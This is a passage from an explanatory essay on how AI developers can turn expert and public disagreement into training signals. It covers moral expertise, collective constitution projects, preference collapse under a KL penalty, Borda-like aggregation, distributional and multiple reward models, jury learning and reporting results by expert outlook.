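| Low back pain | 9 | 8,100 | 8 | 3 |
| Neck pain | 11 | 8,184 | 162 | 0 |

On the back-pain panel, a single expert made all eight changes due to patients' preferences. The other experts may not have been ignoring patients. Coulter, Whitley and colleagues acknowledge in *Determining the Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization for Chronic Neck Pain* (2018) that RAND's definition of appropriateness relies heavily on safety and effectiveness. The question the experts were asked therefore had little to do with preferences. Patients may also have wanted roughly what the experts had already approved. Still, a developer who gives a panel a summary of users' wishes should not assume that it will affect the ratings.

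### The case for moral expertise

In a short 1972 article, *Moral Experts*, Peter Singer rejected the philosopher C. D. Broad's view that telling people what they ought to do was no part of a moral philosopher's job. He argued that working out what to do requires gathering facts, understanding moral concepts and noticing bad arguments. Someone with training in these skills, and time to use them, should reach well-founded conclusions more often than someone without either. On this view, moral experts are better at a kind of reasoning that everyone attempts, and they need no special access to moral truth.

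Singer's argument is persuasive about mistakes in reasoning. Someone may believe both that withdrawing treatment is always wrong and that patients may always refuse it, without noticing the tension that a good ethicist would see. The case for relying on experts is stronger still in religious law, because a user who wants to follow the Hanafi school needs someone who knows what it teaches. The jurist's authority comes from the user's existing commitment to that school.

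David Archard replied in 2011 that moral philosophers build their theories from common-sense morality and test them against it, so they cannot claim to know better than the ordinary people whose judgments they start from. One objection is that linguists also start from ordinary speakers' judgments and still know things about grammar that speakers do not, though this knowledge does not give linguists the right to tell people how to speak.

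Experiments only modestly support the defenders of moral expertise. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers and other people to judge moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and a later study found the same even when philosophers had time to reflect. In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists for five biases and found that they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. But these experiments measured quick verdicts on invented cases, while Singer's claim concerns careful argument.

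It is also hard for other people to recognise a moral expert. Sarah McGrath compares moral judgment with weather forecasting. Anyone can check a forecast by looking out of the window, but there is no similar way to check whether someone judges abortion correctly. Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. People tend to regard those who agree with them as wise, so a developer who looks for ethicists with "good judgment" may end up with ones who share the developer's values.

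Even if moral experts exist, their skill is of limited help on these questions, because legitimate disagreement, by definition, does not rest on bad arguments that an ethicist could expose. Someone who believes that every moral question has a right answer could still treat agreement among a large majority of ethicists as some evidence of what that answer is. This would justify telling users which way most experts lean, but it would be a weak reason to stop users from acting on the other view.

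### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes an alternative to expert panels that Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried in 2023. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers merged similar statements, turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution" and trained a small model on it. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge.

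The researchers sorted voters into two groups by how they voted and looked for statements that both groups supported. The score they used is roughly the product of the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64, while one with 100% in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.50. If the groups are the same size, the second statement's average support is only five points lower. This scoring protects the smaller group from principles it dislikes, but it also removes the hardest questions. The constitution took no side on whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty, because the groups disagreed.

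OpenAI published its collective alignment project in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked chatbot replies to value-laden questions and gave their reasons. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. It changed some passages where people disagreed, but kept its restrictions on political content tailored to particular groups. In 2026 it released CoVal, a dataset of rubrics based on participants' reasons.

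In late 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta and Cohere. Members of the public in the United States and India read briefing material and discussed the options in small groups before giving their final opinions. Discussion takes longer than a quick ranking task, but it gives people a chance to learn the facts.

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the opinion of a whole population to within about three percentage points, but it is much less precise for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, and the margin of error for their opinion would be around 22 points. People who have survived a suicide attempt or who follow a minority school of religious law could have the most at stake but hardly affect the result. A developer would have to recruit them separately.

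In both projects, the company also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Public input of this kind is advice, and a company can reject it as easily as it can reject advice from a psychiatrist.

### Experts set the range and others choose

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, proposes that citizens choose a society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the public health service should offer, used a similar arrangement. From 2002 it consulted a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public about values, and specialists then assessed the treatments. The Council advised, for example, that NICE should not value health more at one age than at another, but could consider age where it affected how well a treatment worked.

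Aims and means are hard to separate fully. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgment whenever they decide that evidence is strong enough, because how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The two sides of the 1997 mammography panel demanded different strengths of evidence largely for this reason. Experts can partly address this by reporting probabilities and letting others decide what probability is high enough.

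For a chatbot, a reasonable version would have three steps. First, specialists check the factual claims. Then a panel with members from several schools of thought decides which answers are defensible. Finally, the user chooses among those answers if the consequences fall mainly on the user, as with a mammogram. When the consequences fall on other people, as with a disputed divorce, a public body or a representative group chooses instead.

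This arrangement moves much of the power to decide to whoever sets the range. For example, ACIP's vote for "individual decision-making" on hepatitis B vaccination could influence parents, even though the phrase sounds like a refusal to impose an answer. Parents who learn that doctors now discuss a vaccine they used to give by default may infer that experts doubt it. The doctors who sued did not accept that the question should be left to individual decision-making.

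Shared decision-making can be a legitimate category. ACIP had earlier used it for the human papillomavirus vaccine in adults aged 27 to 45, after finding through its usual framework for weighing evidence that the benefit varied between individuals and that routine vaccination would be costly. A panel that leaves a question to users should have to explain why, as it would for a firm recommendation.

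### Which schools count as competent

Somebody also has to decide whose opinions can be included in the range. The Jewish law committee accepts any opinion that gets six votes, but the Rabbinical Assembly first has to decide who sits on the committee. In the ACIP case, a judge decided that two recent papers on vaccines did not amount to expertise. If a separate body certifies the experts, somebody has to choose its members too, so at some point a body has to be accepted without another one certifying it.

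In the Amman Message, Muslim scholars tried to reach wide agreement on who is qualified to issue fatwas (religious rulings). In 2005 King Abdullah II of Jordan convened about 200 scholars from some 50 countries, who recognised eight schools of law: four Sunni, two Shia, the Ibadi and the Zahiri. Their statement also said nobody should issue fatwas without the qualifications that the schools require. This carries more weight than one school's list because scholars recognised schools whose rulings they reject. However, it leaves out reformers who belong to no school, and the scholars who agreed to it were invited by a king.

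The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that a layperson choosing between rival experts can compare their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. The record is usually the best guide, but it is missing on contested values, for the reason McGrath gives, and available only for the factual part of an expert's work. For example, a school that recommends reparative therapy because it expects the treatment to work has made a prediction that researchers can test.

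A developer could therefore judge schools by their reasoning rather than their conclusions. It could require a school's representatives to get the checkable facts right, derive their rulings from sources or principles they have stated in advance, and describe a rival view in terms its supporters accept. Members of the rival schools could grade these descriptions without knowing who wrote them. A racist or a fraud might still pass, so the developer would also need fixed limits, such as refusing any answer that denies a group equal moral standing. Those limits are value judgments too, so the developer should publish them under its own name, along with the schools it excluded and its reasons, rather than present them as the panel's findings.

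## Whether a reward signal can carry disagreement

### From a six-to-three vote to a one-sided chatbot

After recording how a panel split, a developer must turn the split into scores for training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which most reward models use to turn comparisons into scores, a six-to-three vote for reply A over reply B corresponds to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between their scores. A reward model trained on the soft label (two-thirds for A, one-third for B) therefore keeps the split, but developers can lose it in the next step, when they train the chatbot to get high scores.

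They usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the original model, so that it doesn't exploit mistakes in the reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the quantity that training maximises as

average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ (Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β is the strength of the penalty. If there are only two possible replies, the best solution is

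odds of A to B = original odds × e^(gap / β)

With equal starting odds and a gap of ln 2, this gives:

| Penalty β | Odds of A to B | Share of users who get B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the panel's split, but small values such as 0.1 are common. Even β = 1 reproduces it only because the original model was equally likely to write A or B. If the original model wrote A nine times as often as B, the trained model would write A 18 times as often as B. If the original model wrote B four times as often as A, the trained model would still write B twice as often as A, although most of the experts preferred A.

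Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, a 51% to 49% split produces a chatbot that always gives the majority's answer. This happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so soft labels alone cannot prevent it.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to the entropy of the chatbot's replies. The best solution then has odds of e^gap, or 2 to 1 here, whatever the original model preferred. In tests on two older language models, a version of this method brought the chatbot's probabilities 29% and 41% closer to those implied by the reward model. The researchers did not measure how closely the chatbot matched people.

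The remedy also sets how often each reply appears, not how often each opinion does. If the model can produce three equally good wordings of A and only one of B, the majority's answer will appear six times as often as the minority's.

### What pooled votes add up to

When a panel compares three or more replies, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the experts' pooled comparisons ranks the replies by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average share of people who prefer a reply to each of the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data in which every pair of replies comes up equally often. Their result concerns hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model doesn't see. On an expert panel, hidden context includes which expert gave each verdict.

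Suppose nine psychiatrists rank three replies to a user who mentions self-harm. Reply A gives the crisis line at once, B asks a question and then gives the line, and C only asks a question. Five rank them A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
| B | 4 of 9 | – | 9 of 9 | 0.72 |
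| C | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – | 0.22 |

Reply A wins a majority against each of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest score. If the developer had never generated C, A would have come first. B may well be a good compromise, since every psychiatrist ranks it first or second. But the panel never chose this way of combining its rankings, and the result depends on which other replies the developer included.

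The rule also rewards dishonest votes. If the five psychiatrists who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.44 and A would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. An expert who considers a reply dangerous and one who finds it slightly cold cast the same vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The majority would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while the minority needs the information badly. Each comparison counts equally, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

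A vote for the better of two replies doesn't show whether the other was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three raters marked each prompt's three replies as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies had majority support, so a developer who kept only the winner would have discarded a reply that most raters accepted.

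That figure is weak evidence about Malaysian culture in particular. The raters accepted 65% of replies overall, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported replies. But a developer can collect the missing information as the study did, by asking raters about each reply separately and requesting a short reason.

### Predicting a spread of scores

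A gap of 0.69 might mean that experts are deeply divided or that nearly all of them see little difference between two replies. A reward model can separate these cases by predicting a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict either an average and a spread, or a probability for each of several scores.

The researchers tested the reward models on crowd workers' comparisons of replies. Half the comparisons were about which reply was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, but the data given to the models did not show which was which. In the models that predicted an average and a spread, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone and 53% on the two combined. A developer who sees a drop like this can tell that something is missing from the data, but not what it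 is.

The researchers then scored each reply by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, their best model scored the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. It was slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66% against 68%).

Comparison votes cannot determine the scale of the averages and spreads a reward model predicts, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the predicted votes unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two additional labels per reply solve this problem. The labels record whether the reply passes a low threshold, such as "acceptable", and a high one, such as "good".

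For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of experts would call a reply acceptable and 16% would call it good, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 3.9 because the experts are much more divided.

Fang and colleagues computed these additional labels from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge instead of asking people for them. Each reply received only one score, so the scores contained no direct information about how people disagreed over it. The method raised a small model's accuracy on one standard benchmark from 72% to between 78% and 82%. On a second benchmark, at least two of the method's three versions did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model. Neither benchmark tests whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement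 among people.

A model that predicts only an average and a spread also treats opinions as a single cluster. The disagreement between Experts A and C, who gave the same replies a 4 and a 2 for disclaimers, would appear as uncertainty around 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a technique from image generation. Its reward model starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form two or more clusters.

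The new model's predicted scores were compared with repeated human ratings of the same replies on a scale of 0 to 4. For helpfulness, its predictions were closer to the human ratings than those of a baseline that assumed the same spread of opinion for every reply. For correctness, the new model was better than the baseline on one measure of distance and slightly worse on two others.

| How people rated helpfulness | Share of replies with separate clusters in the predicted scores |
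|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

Clustered predictions become more common as people disagree more, but they are an unreliable sign of a split. Nearly half of them are for replies that people had rated within a point of each other, because such replies make up more than half of the data. Some of these replies may in fact be disputed, and the few raters happened to miss it.

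A developer can also use the predicted scores to decide when to abstain. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons their model was least certain about, its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 81% to 88%. A RAND/UCLA panel likewise withholds a verdict when its members disagree, but a reward model may be uncertain for other reasons.

### Training several reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small group of weighted reward models. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies A and B, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. Developers can then train a separate chatbot with each reward model.

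The algorithm adds reward models one at a time. It trains the first on the shares of votes, subtracts the models' combined predictions from the actual shares and trains the next model on the remainder. It then adjusts the models' weights and repeats. If two-thirds of experts prefer option A to option B, the first model predicts a share of 1 for A. This leaves a remainder of −0.33, which pushes the second model towards B. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the two models together reproduce the split exactly.

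Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on how many people gave their opinions. Halving the permitted error (the average squared difference between predicted and real shares) roughly doubles that number. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated group of models can be computationally intractable even for one prompt, so their algorithm looks for an approximately calibrated one.

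The experiments used four datasets. Three contained human judgments, from about four to eight annotators per item, and the fourth used scores from AI reward models. In many cases, two to four reward models together matched the actual split in preferences better than any single model that had to pick a side on every pair.

That standard is easy to meet, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a share of 0.67. The advantage should come after training, when the minority's reward model would still have its own chatbot. Halpern and colleagues had the reward models rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not train the chatbots.

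The reward models may not match any expert's actual views. Suppose half the experts want the crisis line first, and half want a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. A developer can't tell from the shares alone whether these are the same experts. The algorithm might therefore produce one reward model that rewards both and another that rewards neither, although no expert holds either combination of views. A developer who has recorded each expert's identity can avoid this by checking which views the same expert holds.

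This method comes closest to the Jewish law committee, which lets several rulings stand. A developer could show users an answer from each chatbot or let them choose one, as a local rabbi chooses among official positions. Halpern and colleagues also suggest choosing a chatbot at random according to the weights. That would preserve the experts' split across users, but each user would get one side's advice without knowing that experts disagree. They acknowledge that on highly contested or sensitive subjects a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer.

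### Dropping the replies that divide the graders

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) remove disputed replies from training. A model writes eight replies to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Two AI judges score every reply from 1 to 5 against a rubric. If their scores differ by more than a set share of the scale, the program replaces the reply's reward with the average reward of the undisputed replies in its group, so training doesn't directly make that reply more or less likely.

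On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, averaging two judges' scores gave a result of 0.307. Dropping the roughly 5% of replies on which the judges disagreed most raised it to 0.347. The best version, which used a different pair of judges and gave more weight to the more confident one, reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best result with a single judge. On a science test, the improvement was not statistically significant (0.412 against 0.406).

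The method is very sensitive to its threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, dropping replies whose scores differed by more than 30% of the scale gave 0.330, compared with 0.314 for dropping none. A threshold of 35% gave 0.273, and one of 15% gave 0.251, below the untrained model's 0.266. Liu and colleagues chose the 30% threshold on this sample, which is part of the test, so their HealthBench results may be somewhat inflated.

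Like a RAND/UCLA panel, the program gives no verdict on a split. But the undisputed replies to the same prompt still influence the model, so leaving out disputed ones can favour one side. Suppose Experts A and C are the graders and the model writes three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Expert A | Expert C | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral and AI reminder | Accepts | Accepts | More likely |
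| Referral only | Accepts | Rejects | Dropped |
| Neither | Rejects | Rejects | Less likely |

The model will include the reminder more and more often, because both experts accept only replies that contain it. The model ends up following Expert C's stricter standard, even though the panel never voted for it. A developer may accept this result if the reminder barely inconveniences users, but should not describe the procedure as neutral.

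Liu and colleagues also warn that the program may discard a reply because one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. A developer could have a person review such replies before dropping them.

### Choosing whose judgments count

In jury learning, the developer decides openly whose opinions the system should follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) applied the method to toxic online comments in *Jury Learning*. They used 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five crowd workers, with 17,280 raters in all. Somewhat like a film recommendation system, their model predicts how a particular rater would score a comment they have never seen. It bases the prediction on the comment's text, what it has learned about the rater, and groups the rater belongs to.

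The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many such juries from the raters, predicts each juror's score and reports the median jury's verdict. It also shows the individual predictions and can find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, whose verdicts differed from an ordinary model's in 14% of cases. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary model that predicts the same score for everyone.

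Jury learning resembles majority rule with a dissent record, except that the votes are predictions. This difference is serious for a minority because *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models of individual annotators are less accurate for people whose opinions are unpopular. Collecting more ratings from a person was not associated with significantly better predictions for them, although the study was correlational. A jury might therefore include a dissenter but predict their votes poorly. Expert C would probably be an exception on disclaimers, since a model that always predicted a 2 would be right 92% of the time.

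A developer can also give some experts more weight than others. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training a medical reward model on cases where clinicians override an AI's recommendation. Each clinician's decisions would be weighted by their estimated capability, based at first on credentials, experience and specialty, then updated as data accumulate. This makes sense if clinicians differ in skill, but it doesn't help a developer decide between two equally capable clinicians who disagree about what a patient is owed.

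### Who tested what

| Method | Closest procedure | Whose judgments the tests used |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a spread | Majority rule with the split recorded, or RAND/UCLA if the developer abstains on uncertain cases | Crowd workers (Siththaranjan and colleagues); hired annotators (Wang and colleagues); mostly hired annotators, with additional labels from AI (Fang and colleagues) |
| Several reward models | Letting several rulings stand | Hired annotators in three datasets, AI scores in the fourth (Halpern and colleagues) |
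| Dropping disputed replies | RAND/UCLA | Two AI judges (Liu and colleagues) |
| Jury learning | Majority rule with dissent recorded | Crowd workers, with juries chosen by moderators (Gordon and colleagues) |

None of these tests used a panel of specialists who had split over a normative question. The methods may still work for such panels, since the mathematics doesn't depend on who votes. But a specialist panel may have only three members, compared with the thousands of raters in crowd-work datasets.

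### Noisy shares from small panels

Suppose two-thirds of a profession prefer reply A. If a developer picks three experts at random, the recorded share varies widely:

| Experts who prefer A | Recorded share | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 44% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 22% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 4% |

More than half the panels would give the wrong share, and about a quarter would show a majority for B. Even with nine experts, the share would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. A single mistake also matters more on a small panel. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that a two-to-one split may mean only that one annotator misread the text.

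Halpern and colleagues offer a partial answer by proving that random variation in who gets asked adds the same amount to every reward model's measured error, so it doesn't change which model is best. With enough items, the noise averages out. A developer can therefore train on thousands of noisy shares without trusting any one of them much.

The proof assumes that the developer draws new annotators at random for each item. If the same three psychiatrists rate everything, adding items measures those three people's views more precisely but reveals nothing more about the profession. A developer with money for 3,000 ratings would learn more about how the profession is split from 30 psychiatrists rating 100 replies each than from three rating 1,000 each.

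### Numbers without reasons

All these methods learn from scores or votes. If a panel splits six to three over whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, and again over whether a phone number is correct, the soft label is 0.67 in both cases. Gordon and colleagues similarly criticize models that predict only vote shares, because a developer also needs to know who disagrees and why. Jury learning identifies who disagrees but doesn't give their reasons.

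Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis suggests a way to use the experts' reasons. A standard causes trouble when it is hidden from the reward model, so the developer can include it in the input. The developer would ask how good a reply is under a stated rule, such as that a chatbot must always identify itself as an AI. Expert C's ratings would train the reward model on that rule and Expert A's on a different one, and it would give a separate score under each. This would need a written standard from every expert, which the dissent record could supply. The phone number would go to a fact-checker, because whether it is correct doesn't depend on an expert's standard.

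### Rewarding replies that offend nobody

A chatbot trained to respect disagreement may learn to avoid saying anything definite. The risk is greatest when the developer lowers a reply's score because of disagreement about it. Wang and colleagues tested such a penalty by scoring replies at the average minus 0.4 times the standard deviation. This improved their model's choices among replies by less than half a percentage point.

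The same formula could favour bland replies on a divided panel. Suppose six of nine experts give a direct reply a 9 and three give it a 2, while all nine give a vague reply a 6. The direct reply has the higher average (6.7), but its standard deviation is 3.3, so its adjusted score is only 5.3. The vague reply ranks higher because its scores don't vary and its adjusted score stays at 6. This ranking may be right if the three experts fear serious harm. If they merely dislike the tone, users miss out on a reply that most of the panel thought excellent.

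A chatbot that mentions both sides may still not reflect how experts are split. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians.

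The models often acknowledged the values on both sides. Yet when the researchers asked each question ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times on 82% of the cases. Its answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians. A model can therefore use balanced wording and still recommend the same option almost every time, which a developer can detect only by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the recommendations. Because the study required the models to choose, it cannot show how often they would hedge in an ordinary conversation.

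### Reporting results by expert outlook

An evaluation can show which experts a chatbot satisfies, even if the reward signal had to combine their judgments. In an invented example, a panel of experts grades the same replies from two chatbots. Twice as many of the experts share Expert A's standard as share Expert C's.

| | Approved under A's standard | Approved under C's standard | Panel average |
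|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Chatbot 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The average does not show this difference. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", or how much worse a model serves a minority than a model designed for that minority would. If a chatbot trained only on C's standard would earn 95% approval from those experts, their regret is 65 points with the first chatbot and 25 with the second. The researchers also propose measuring "pluralism fidelity", or how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of people's answers. A chatbot that picked sides at random in the right proportions would score well on pluralism fidelity, so this measure cannot replace minority regret.

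*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) similarly breaks down its results by oncologist. For one oncologist's 47 patients, a specialised model earned a reward 0.10 higher than GPT-5.2's, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.17. However, each oncologist had different patients, so a difference between groups could come from the patients rather than the doctors' outlooks. Having every group of experts grade the same replies avoids this problem.

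The developer also has to sort experts by outlook. Chandak and colleagues did something close to this by estimating, from each physician's choices, how much weight they gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and fairness to others. Most of the models' weightings fell within the physicians' range. But for 14 of the 25 physicians, 50 choices were too few to show that they weighted the four values unequally. Sorting experts by the standards they state before rating would probably be more reliable.

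Separate scores also need enough data. If a group of experts approves 70% of 50 replies, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a developer should publish the number of replies and experts behind each score.
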